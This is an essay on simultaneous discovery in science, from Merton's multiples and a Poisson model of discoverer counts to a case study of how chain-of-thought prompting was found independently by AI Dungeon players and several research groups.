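# Simultaneous discovery in deep learning as evidence that research is replaceable

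## Multiple discovery and Merton's case that discoveries are inevitable

Multiple discovery, also called simultaneous discovery, occurs when two or more people or groups independently find the same thing. The best-known cases come from older science, but there are recent ones in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most current artificial intelligence, where separate groups have published the same method within weeks or months of each other. Many people take these cases as a sign that individual papers matter less than they seem to. The research in a machine-learning paper was replaceable if, had the group never written it, someone else would have done so soon afterward.

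The gap between the first and second public appearance of an idea is easy to confuse with the expected delay, which is how much later, on average, the idea would have appeared if its first discoverers had not found it. Anyone can calculate the gap from two dates, but nobody can observe the expected delay, because the first discoverers did find the idea. The argument for replaceability depends on inferring short expected delays from short gaps. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on some technical background and partly on an old debate in the sociology of science.

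A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with examples and adjusting the weights to improve the match. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from what comes before it. The prompt is the text a user gives it to start from. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing network, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of output with high rewards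 more likely.

Researchers in this field usually post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read, before referees have judged it, so most ideas have a public date accurate to the day. When two preprints report the same idea, the later one often describes the earlier as "concurrent work". Authors use the label to say that they did not build on the other paper. Conferences also use it for convenience, to excuse authors from comparing their results with anything posted in the few months before the deadline, so a paper can count as concurrent even if the authors read it while they were still working. Here, twin papers are papers that report the same idea and whose authors worked independently. A follower paper varies an idea that its authors had already read about, so it is not evidence of independent discovery, however soon it comes out.

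### From a list of inventions to Merton's multiples

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the standard historical examples. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection. Edison in the United States, Swan in Britain and Lodygin in Russia all have claims to the light bulb, and Bell and Gray filed for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time.

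In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901, and listed 148 inventions, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) recounts. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an invention does not depend on any single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

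Ogburn and Thomas, for example, named at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Since railways and electric motors both already existed, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The argument is persuasive for inventions that combine two familiar parts, since anyone who knows both parts could combine them. But it relies on hindsight, because a list of successful combinations leaves out pairs of familiar parts that nobody thought to combine, or that someone combined a century late.

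The subject's vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who called a discovery a multiple if two or more scientists made it independently, and a singleton if, as far as is known, it was made only once. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, whether because of a social need or because of developments inside the science. He also observed that the theory's own history supported it, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had remarked on multiples and drawn similar conclusions from them, often with no sign of knowing that anyone had done so before.

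Merton did not require the discoverers to be close in time. In a passage that *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes, he allowed that discoveries far apart by the calendar might still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if the societies had reached similar states of knowledge. The discovery of the Bernoulli numbers fits this account. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found them, though their cultures had hardly any contact. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered concept in biochemistry, objects that ripeness of the times cannot explain rediscoveries that come years or decades after the original. If the times were already ripe, others should have made the discovery sooner. Merton's allowance is reasonable as sociology, but we can learn little from a theory this loose about how long a discovery would have taken without its first discoverer,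 which is what matters for replaceability.

### The forestalled multiple

Merton's list had 264 multiples, more than the one from 1922. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) give the same total in *Is Science Inevitable?* The list alone could show only that multiples are common, but Merton claimed much more in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces, he wrote that singletons, rather than multiples, are the residual cases that need special explanation, and that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including the ones that look like singletons.

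To defend this claim, Merton had to explain why many discoveries are credited to only one person. His explanation was that these were forestalled multiples, discoveries that others would have made if the first publication had not stopped them looking. Once a result is in print, the people working towards it have no reason to finish, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been two or more. Merton's evidence that this happens often was indirect, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

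The most direct evidence comes from scientists who report dropping a project after learning that someone else had completed it. This was common enough by 1958 that one purpose of the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American clearing house for research information, was to spare scientists the distress of having a manuscript ready to send off and then finding that somebody had already done the work. An abandoned manuscript is good evidence of a forestalled multiple, since the second scientist had nearly made the discovery, but a half-formed project is much weaker evidence because some of those projects would have failed. Merton conceded that historians usually do not know how many people worked on a problem without solving it.

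Merton's second line of evidence is how scientists behave in races for priority, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments. Researchers hide early results and publish prematurely to stake a claim, and a sample of eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent motive for their work after curiosity. Researchers who behave this way evidently believe that someone else is about to make the same discovery, and they are well placed to judge. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority. On one of them, Freud persuaded his collaborator Josef Breuer to publish early because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results.

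The same material can also count against the general claim. Freud looked back fondly on an earlier period of isolation, when he could publish long after making his discoveries because he had no priority to defend. He imagined then that science would ignore him during his lifetime and that someone would "infallibly" come upon the same things some decades later. If scientists hurry when rivals are close behind, Freud's lack of hurry suggests that some discoveries have no close rivals. Merton held that every discovery is a potential multiple. But even if Freud was right that someone would eventually rediscover his ideas, an idea that would take decades to reappear is not replaceable in a sense that matters to someone deciding whether to work on it now.

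Merton's third strand is the rediscovery of unpublished work, and it comes closest to an experiment. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many of his results unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. For the rest of science, it was almost as if he had never done the work, which is the situation we have to imagine when we ask whether research is replaceable. Cavendish established the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785, a little over a decade later. The relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law was in Cavendish's notes by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827, more than forty years later.

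Such cases are also subject to a selection effect. Historians reading a dead scientist's papers recognise a discovery because other scientists later made it again. A correct and important idea that nobody has found since would look to them like an obscure note. These manuscripts therefore show that rediscovery happens, but we can learn little from them about how often it doesn't.

### Why Merton did not call co-discoverers superfluous

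People who cite multiples as proof that individual researchers are dispensable often have Merton in mind, but he rejected the usual argument for that conclusion. The argument is that if two people make the same discovery, one of them was unnecessary, because the other would have made it anyway. Merton called this "logically air-tight and sociologically false", for two reasons.

A discovery enters science only if other scientists notice it. Many findings were published but went unread until another scientist rediscovered them. A second or third independent report makes the field more likely to take up the idea at once. It also helps confirm that the idea is true, although Merton noted that scientists sometimes independently make the same mistake.

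His other reason is that the odds of a discovery depend on how many people are working on it. A discovery that is close to certain when twenty groups pursue it may be far from certain when only two do. Merton feared that funders who saw multiple discoveries as waste would award a single grant per problem, and so make the discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for some period. In present terms, the discovery rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that someone else in the field finds a given idea, depends on how many capable people are looking. Removing one group from many barely changes the rate, but the reasoning fails if every group leaves the work to the others, because then no one is looking.

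Merton thought that other people would eventually have made all of a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them, each supplying a part. On this view, genius speeds up science but isn't strictly necessary to it. Merton did not measure how much later the discoveries would have come without the genius.

### The Poisson model

Merton's list leaves out discoveries made only once, so it cannot show directly what fraction of discoveries are multiples. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price saw that it might be possible to estimate that fraction from how many people made each multiple discovery. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples in a tree. No one grabs some of the apples, one man grabs each of some others, and several men grab for the same apple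 in a few cases. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea from 1978 on.

The mathematics is that of the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare event happens when there are many independent chances for it. Suppose that each potential discovery has the same mean number μ of discoverers. The probability that exactly *k* people make it is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

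Dividing the formula for three by the formula for two gives P(3)/P(2) = μ/3. The ratio of triplets to doublets in a list of multiples is therefore enough to find μ, and the formula then gives the number of singletons, which nobody counted. The usual breakdown of Merton's 264 cases has 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 34 larger multiples, so μ = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. The table scales the model to match the 179 doublets.

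| Number of independent discoverers | Model, μ = 0.85 | Merton's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 490 | not countable |
| 1 | 419 | not counted |
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 34 |

In the model, 662 of about 1,150 potential discoveries are made, and 243 of those 662, or 37 per cent, are multiples. The share is 42 per cent in Price's orchard, where μ is exactly 1.

This result only partly supports Merton's thesis. A share of multiples above one third should surprise a historian who thinks of them as curiosities. But the same calculation makes singletons the majority, and chance alone produces them when the average idea has about one discoverer. The model also leaves 490 ideas undiscovered, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of inevitability.

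The estimate of 490 undiscovered ideas deserves little trust, though. The doublets and triplets fix the ratio between neighbouring sizes, and the zero row comes from extending the formula two steps beyond the data. Models that include the spread of news about successes and failures produce the same distribution of multiples with different numbers of undiscovered ideas. A variant closer to how science works starts at the first discovery and counts how many others make it before the news stops them. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, its mean is 2 × 51/179, or 0.57, and multiples make up 43 per cent of discoveries. This version fits the doublets and triplets just as well, but it has no zero row and so gives no evidence about whether any idea goes undiscovered.

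The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Merton's list has 34 multiples with four or more discoverers, where the model predicts 13. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in larger collections of multiples. The reason is probably that some ideas attract many researchers and others almost none, whereas the Poisson model gives them all the same μ. If μ varies, the popular ideas supply most of the doublets and triplets, and the unpopular ones add mainly to the singletons, so the simple model undercounts singletons. Any mixture of rates that yields 179 doublets and 51 triplets must also yield at least 419 singletons, which means that Merton's 264 multiples are at most 39 per cent of all the discoveries made. The figure of 37 per cent is therefore close to the maximum, assuming that nobody stops when a rival publishes. It is also an average over ideas with very different rates,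 which makes it a poor guide to any particular paper.

### Objections to the lists

The Poisson calculation assumes that each entry on the list is one discovery made several times. The economist Jacob Schmookler questioned this in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), because the entries name broad classes, and inventions with the same name may be quite different things. For example, Ogburn and Thomas gave five claimants to the steamboat. Among them, Claude de Jouffroy ran a paddle boat on the Saône in 1783, James Rumsey drove a boat on the Potomac in 1787 by pumping a jet of water out of the stern, and Robert Fulton began a commercial service on the Hudson in 1807. The steamboat is a multiple if the discovery is any boat that moves by steam, but Jouffroy and Rumsey did not make one that could pay its way on a river.

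The objection is right about many entries, but in mathematics multiples remain even when the discoveries are described precisely. A theorem has an exact statement, so we can tell whether two people proved the same one. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) collects dozens of such cases. Two mathematicians published non-elementary proofs of the prime number theorem in 1896. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a 1926 conjecture of van der Waerden's, both using the same inequality from geometry. The graph theorist Frank Harary thought independent discovery was "probably more the rule than the exception" in his fast-growing field.

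A further reply to Schmookler is that a paper can be replaceable without an identical substitute, as long as a different invention would have served the same purpose. Rumsey's jet boat is a poor duplicate of Fulton's steamer, but whether it would have been an adequate replacement depends on what shippers on the Hudson needed. Broad labels therefore overstate the number of true duplicates, while very narrow ones can hide adequate substitutes.

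The lists of 148 inventions and 264 multiples also don't show what share of discoveries were multiples, because nobody counted the discoveries that one person made alone in the same period. The Poisson model estimates that missing number, but any bias in how the list was compiled carries over into the estimate. A discovery with six claimants leaves quarrels in letters and biographies that a doublet may not, so compilers may have found the large multiples more easily. If they did, the list exaggerates the ratio of triplets to doublets, and therefore the share of multiples. A better method is to sample discoveries without regard to whether they had rivals and then count those that did, as later researchers have done.

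Another difficulty is that the forestalled multiple is hard to refute. If a discovery has only one discoverer, Merton can reply that publication stopped the rest. He acknowledged the problem, calling the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". It can still be tested to some extent, because publication cannot stop researchers it fails to reach, and the theory predicts rediscovery in those cases. Cavendish's papers support that prediction, and so does a case of Whitty's from group theory. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a classification theorem in 1979, most of which Camille Jordan had published in a treatise in 1870. The rediscovery took 109 years, perhaps because, as the mathematician Peter Cameron suggests, the theorem was of little use until a much larger classification came into view.

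Evidence about who was able to make a discovery can also count against calling it a forestalled multiple. In 1977 Stanley Fiorini and Robin Wilson conjectured a property of certain planar graphs, and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at about that time, so the conjecture was a multiple. Tom Fowler gave a long and difficult proof in his 1998 doctoral thesis. His teacher, Robin Thomas, was a leading exponent of the advanced methods the proof relies on. Whitty judges that the chance of a simultaneous proof that year "must have been very remote", because the few people who could use these methods coordinated their work. If he is right, Fowler did not forestall anyone. Merton can still maintain that someone would have proved the conjecture eventually, but that claim has no time limit, so it cannot be used to judge whether Fowler's proof was replaceable.

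### Four questions for each case

These objections suggest what to ask of any pair of papers before treating them as evidence.

The number of times an idea was discovered can depend heavily on how much detail is used to decide whether two versions are the same. *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of repeatedly rediscovered statistical models, treats a process described by Udny Yule in 1925 and one described by Herbert Simon in 1955 as separate discoveries because the two men used different mathematics. Each then has two later rediscoveries. If the two processes are counted as one, the pair of triplets becomes a single idea discovered six times. The historian Thomas Kuhn instead divided up a textbook multiple, the conservation of energy. He saw no simultaneous discovery there, only the rapid appearance of separate pieces from which others soon assembled the theory. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*,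 defines the phenomenon by "similar" theories or inventions, which leaves the required degree of similarity open. For machine learning, it is usually best to state the idea both as a general approach and as a specific method with its equations or experimental recipe, and then ask at which level the papers agree.

Publication dates also need care, because they can misrepresent how far apart two discoveries were. Seki's work on the Bernoulli numbers appeared in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Both men were dead by then, and a family quarrel may have delayed Bernoulli's book, so we can infer very little from those dates about when either man had the idea. Preprint dates can make discoveries look closer together than they were, since a group that sees a rival's preprint may rush out its own within days.

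Simultaneous discoveries may not be independent if they share authors, or if the discoverers shared an employer or talked to each other. A shared employer or a conversation doesn't prove that an idea travelled, but either makes the pair weaker evidence that a stranger would have found it. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved the theorem known as Wedderburn's little theorem, and Whitty points out that they were at the same institution when they were working on it. In 1884 Freud was working on the medical uses of cocaine, broke off to visit his fiancée, and suggested to an ophthalmologist friend that he look into it as an anaesthetic for the eye. Another friend, Carl Koller, did the decisive experiment, but Freud had spoken to him about cocaine too. From their publications alone, Freud and Koller would seem to have worked independently.

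Last, did a shared trigger, such as a new model, dataset, tool or announcement, set several groups on the same idea at once? Whitty calls this kind of trigger in mathematics an "unlocking idea". Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, both building on a breakthrough from 2005. Three independent proofs of a result about algebraic objects called Moufang loops appeared around 2003, all relying on a classification theorem from 1987. People who respond to the same trigger can still work independently, so a trigger does not disqualify a multiple. The trigger's date shows how long the idea had been within reach. Two groups that publish a fortnight apart, one month after the release of a new model, found the idea almost as soon as anyone could have. If the same tools had instead been available for five years, everyone, including those two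 groups, would have missed the idea for nearly all of that time.

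## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

In November 2021 a group at Google reported that language models do arithmetic much better when they write out their working before answering. Two months later, another Google paper reported the same for mathematical word problems. The idea is now mostly known as chain of thought, and it underlies the specially trained "reasoning" models that were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The two papers share an author, and players of an online game had been using the trick since July 2020, so the case is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than the dates of the papers alone suggest.

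### Why written steps help

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers in sequence, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps however hard the question is. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, a model that has to answer at once must rely on memory or guess. Newer designs may relax this limit. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) summarises a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which departs from the sequential approach of most reasoning models.

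Long addition, the first example in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), shows the difficulty well. A model that answers 29 + 57 directly has to write the 8 of 86 first, but that digit is 8 rather than 7 only because 9 + 7 makes 16 and carries a 1. This is manageable with two-digit numbers. With ten-digit numbers, a carry can run from the last digit to the first, so the first digit of the answer may depend on every digit in the question.

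Nye and colleagues had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", the text between the question and the answer. The scratchpad for 29 + 57 has four lines, in which C stands for the carry.

| Line of the scratchpad | What the model has done |
| --- | --- |
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copied the sum and set the carry to 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | Added 9 and 7, written 6 and carried 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | Added 2, 5 and the carried 1, written 8 and carried 0 |
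| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front of the other digits |

The model then gives its answer, 86. No line requires more than adding two digits and a carry, and a longer sum gets a longer scratchpad. Each line becomes part of the text, so the model can read the carry from it when writing the next line instead of keeping track of it internally. Writing the carry down also forces the model to choose either 0 or 1, where small errors in an internal value could otherwise build up over a long calculation.

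A wrong digit still spoils everything after it. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021) models this simply by assuming that if each of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, the whole calculation is correct with probability *p*ⁿ. Over five steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of a correct result from 59 to 95 per cent. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore make written working far more useful, which matters for the later argument about whether the models of 2020 were ready for it.

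### What the scratchpad experiments found

The Google group started with pretrained models of 2 million to 137 billion parameters (weights). For addition, they fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at the largest size. On numbers of nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

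The scratchpad examples contain more information than bare questions and answers, so the models may have learned more during training. To check, the group took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve their direct answers, so the gain seems to come mostly from writing the steps while solving the problem.

The second task was to evaluate polynomials. To find the value of −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes the three terms as −7, 7 and 5, then adds them to get 5. With four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the 137-billion-parameter model answered 8.8 per cent of the problems correctly without a scratchpad and 20.1 per cent with one. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model answered 31.8 per cent correctly without a scratchpad and 50.7 per cent with one.

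The most ambitious task was to predict the output of Python programs. The scratchpad for this task was a trace, listing each line of code as it ran and the values of the variables at that point. On short artificial programs, tracing raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 20 to 41.5 per cent. When the model was given only a few examples instead, accuracy rose from 11 to 26.5 per cent, though the researchers had to relax the scoring because the model kept mislabelling its final result.

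Tracing did worse at first on programs written by people. After fine-tuning on 374 programming tasks, the model that answered directly solved 10.3 per cent of the test tasks, and the model with a scratchpad solved 5.1 per cent. When the group added 17,000 programs written by a model to the training data, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3 per cent and the direct score fell to 5.1. Training on two further datasets raised the scratchpad score to 26.6 per cent, but the group did not report a direct model trained on the same extra data, so the fairest comparison is 17.3 with 5.1. A model fine-tuned to use a scratchpad may need many worked traces before it outperforms one that answers directly.

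### Eight worked examples in a prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used no fine-tuning. They wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and put them in the prompt before the question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution, written out in ordinary English, is that two cans of three make six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the example gave only the answer 11, but when the example included the reasoning, it calculated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

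The group used the same eight examples on four collections of word problems, and four examples from the training data on a fifth, multiple-choice collection. The gains were largest on the hardest collection, GSM8K, a set of school problems that take several steps. Written reasoning raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from about 18 to 57 per cent. The previous record was 55 per cent, which OpenAI had set with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model trained to check its answers. On problems with a single step, written reasoning helped very little or lowered the score.

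Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The larger models' reasoning was usually sound when the answer was right. In 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, the researchers found only two that reached the right number by luck. In 50 wrong answers, a little under half of the chains were correct apart from a small slip, such as a calculator error or one missing step.

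Three control experiments help explain why the method works. In the first, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. It did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model extra tokens to compute over but recorded no intermediate results, so extra computation alone does not seem to be enough. In the second, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, which didn't help either. In the third, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not on GSM8K, perhaps because the hard part is turning a long story into an equation.

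In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples as well and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, this raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, an easier collection. Kojima's group presented their method as a variant of Wei's, so theirs is a follower paper.

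### What came before

Wang Ling and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before either Google group did, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). They collected about 100,000 algebra problems with explanations in ordinary language, and trained a model from scratch to produce an explanation before giving the answer. Wei and colleagues credit them with the approach.

They also credit a group at OpenAI, where Karl Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K in October 2021 with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 problems with human-written, step-by-step solutions, and the group fine-tuned GPT-3 models to produce such solutions. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when fine-tuned to write a solution first, compared with 5.2 per cent when fine-tuned to give only the answer. This is also the central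 finding of the scratchpad paper, which came from a rival company and used a different kind of problem. A month or two earlier still, in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Gabriel Recchia had taught a small model long division by fine-tuning it on worked demonstrations.

Players of AI Dungeon found the technique before all of these except Ling. The game is a text adventure in which a language model improvises the story as the player types. In July 2020 it began offering a version that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's new model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then gave direct access only to selected testers, so the game was one of the few ways for the public to try GPT-3. According to Gwern, the model failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when players just asked for the answer, but they could get the right answer by inventing a character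 and having it talk through the problem with them.

Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of the original discussions, including threads on the anonymous message board 4chan and two Twitter posts of 17 July. In one thread a player used the fictional wise wolf Holo, and in another the arithmetic came from Lilly, a character in a visual novel. Robertson (2020) took a more technical approach in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, adding up a list of numbers by splitting the job among separate runs of GPT-3 inside AI Dungeon. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and thought that anyone patient could reproduce the result in an hour. This method also relies on the model writing down partial results for later use, but it differs slightly because each run handles one piece of the problem.

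In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought the trick closer to the academic literature with *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which includes a prompt telling the model to solve a problem by splitting it into steps. Kojima's group later tested that wording alongside their own. The table gives the approximate time between the players' discovery and each later work.

| Work | How the model comes to write its steps | Months after July 2020 |
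| --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds and McDonell | An instruction in the prompt | 7 |
| Recchia | Fine-tuning on worked long division | 14 |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Fine-tuning on solutions that people wrote | 15 |
| Nye and colleagues | Fine-tuning, or a few examples in the prompt | 16 |
| Wei and colleagues | Eight examples in the prompt | 18 |
| Kojima and colleagues | One sentence in the prompt | 22 |

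### How independent were the discoveries?

People came up with the idea that a model should write intermediate steps before its answer at least half a dozen times. Wei's group may have been the first to systematically test a more specific version, a prompt with a few worked examples in ordinary English. But the two Google papers differed little, since Nye's group had already put worked polynomials in a prompt, and Ling and Cobbe had already used ordinary English. Wei and colleagues themselves describe their method as a combination of written rationales with prompting by example. That is a good reason to think someone else would soon have combined them, regardless of how close together the two papers appeared.

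The short gap between the two papers is almost no evidence of what outsiders would have found, because the two groups were connected. Wei and all eight coauthors belonged to Google's Brain team, as did most of Nye's group. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers, so the second group had direct contact with the first. The two projects may still have started separately, but the papers don't show whether they did.

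Cobbe's and Nye's papers make a much better pair. They came from competing companies within weeks of each other, and Nye's doesn't cite Cobbe, Ling or Recchia. Nye's group may still have known of their work, but both groups had their own reasons to try written steps. Several people on Nye's paper had found earlier in 2021 that their models could write programs but couldn't predict what the programs would do, and they developed the scratchpad to address that failure. Cobbe's group needed full solutions for the model that checked the answers.

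The preprint dates may not reflect the order of publication. Gwern's directory runs roughly from newest to oldest and lists the scratchpad paper just below Cobbe's, so a version of the scratchpad paper may have been public before its November preprint. This hardly affects the case for independence, because Cobbe's group could not have collected and checked thousands of written solutions in the few weeks between the two papers and must have settled on the approach earlier. I would call these twin papers in their general idea, though their methods are different inventions.

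The players' discovery looks more independent of the laboratories than anything else on the list, because hobbyists on a message board had no access to Google's unpublished work and little reason to read a 2017 paper on algebra problems. It is harder to say whether the laboratories were independent of the players. Gwern writes that enthusiasts discussed the trick widely and that it featured on Gwern's own GPT-3 page, where researchers could easily have seen it. Gwern also says that academic groups later "rediscovered" it, and puts the word in quotation marks. The journalist Alex Reisner goes further in a summary of *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, and says the industry is just copying the gamers' trick. The early date makes copying possible, but we would need evidence that someone in one of these groups knew of the threads to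 show that it happened.

GPT-3 prompted all of the players' discoveries. OpenAI had described the model at the end of May 2020, so the players found the trick within weeks of their first chance to look. A large crowd with a new tool evidently made discoveries quickly. The professionals took more than a year longer to publish, even though OpenAI's staff had GPT-3 before anyone else and Google had a model of similar size by 2021.

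If the professionals didn't know of the players' work, the case resembles that of Cavendish, whose unpublished results others had to rediscover. The 14 to 16 months before the papers by Recchia, Cobbe and Nye are then a rough measure of how long researchers took to find the idea without help from its first discoverers. This is longer than the two months between the famous papers, but short compared with Cavendish's decades. Unaided rediscovery would have taken longer if the trick reached the laboratories by word of mouth, and less time if the laboratories already knew it and saw no reason to publish.

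### Did the slow spread hold back progress?

Those 16 months became the subject of an argument about AI safety. Some researchers had argued for drawing out the hidden abilities of existing models early, so that nobody is surprised by them later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, opposes deliberate attempts to advance AI and argues that drawing out such abilities also speeds it up, with chain of thought as an example. According to the post, only a small circle around AI Dungeon knew of the technique for "a few years", which "drastically slowed down progress", and laboratories began to fine-tune models on it once it became public, with large gains. "A few years" is an exaggeration, since even Wei's paper came only 18 months after the players' discovery. But a year and a half is long enough to matter in this field if the rest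 of the account is right.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in the comments for the basis of the post's claim that the slowdown had been drastic. In a longer reply, a commenter who appears to be Paul Christiano, whose views the post criticises and who worked at OpenAI until early 2021, disputed nearly every step. The commenter argued that chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to use it productively, around the time of PaLM. The commenter also doubted that AI Dungeon was the source, saying that people in the laboratories had discussed the idea many times and that it is "just the thing you try" if you want a model to do mathematics. In the commenter's view, the delay barely affected the pace of AI, and any effect came through investment, because less impressive models attract less money.

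Conjecture answered that several sources had told them the idea came from AI Dungeon and that people had kept it from spreading. They added that chain of thought made models more impressive to outsiders, so earlier publicity would have brought in money sooner, with compounding effects. A commenter objected that compounding adds nothing if progress is exponential, and asked why a discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it arrives.

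Some algebra shows why that question matters. Let C be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that it grows in proportion to itself, so that C(t) = C₀e^(kt). If chain of thought multiplies capability by a factor *m* from the time *s* when the field adopts it, then at any later time

C(t) = m C₀ e^(kt).

The adoption date *s* does not appear in the result. The field is worse off until it adopts the idea, and then catches up completely. But if the idea adds a fixed amount A that then grows with everything else, the result is

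C(t) = C₀e^(kt) + A e^(k(t − s)),

and late adoption leaves a permanent loss. Conjecture's own example was of the second kind, a discovery that attracts an extra two billion dollars of investment, which then grows by 20 per cent a year. The technique itself seems closer to the first kind, because it works on whatever model is available and Wei's group found that it helped large models more. So the slow spread probably mattered little through the technique and could have mattered more through money, which the sceptical reply partly concedes.

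The claim that models weren't ready is only partly right. Players got correct arithmetic out of GPT-3 in 2020, and Nye's 137-billion-parameter model, somewhat smaller than GPT-3, more than doubled its score on polynomials when given a few examples. Andy Matuschak treats the episode as a warning in his notes, because it took about a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper to discover that a released model could do much more than people had thought. But doubling a low score doesn't necessarily make a useful product, and Nye's model still got four in five polynomials wrong. Wei's prompts raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent, and only later, stronger models scored near or above 50 per cent. Wei's GPT-3 results don't show what the 2020 model could do, because they come from versions that OpenAI had since trained further.

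The most direct test would be to run the original GPT-3 on GSM8K with and without Wei's eight examples. OpenAI no longer offers that model to the public, but Meta's OPT-175B, built in 2022 to match it, could be used instead. A score of 40 per cent would mean that a valuable ability went unused for a year and a half, while a score of 10 per cent would support the sceptics.

Dated notes or code from 2020 that show staff at OpenAI or Google prompting models to write out their steps would confirm that the idea was already common there. The published record offers some support for this. The reply cites Minerva, Google's 2022 mathematical model, as work that owed nothing to the game. Aitor Lewkowycz, the first author of the Minerva paper, was also an author of the scratchpad paper, so Lewkowycz did not need a message board to hear of the idea in 2022. But this does not show where the scratchpad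 group got the idea in 2021.

It would also help to know what limited progress after the idea was public. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had already suggested using reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers and let it learn to use the scratchpad without supervision. Yet this kind of training became a standard major stage only in 2025, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025). Models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations without examples to copy, so the prompt has become less important. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20 to 80 per cent more time.

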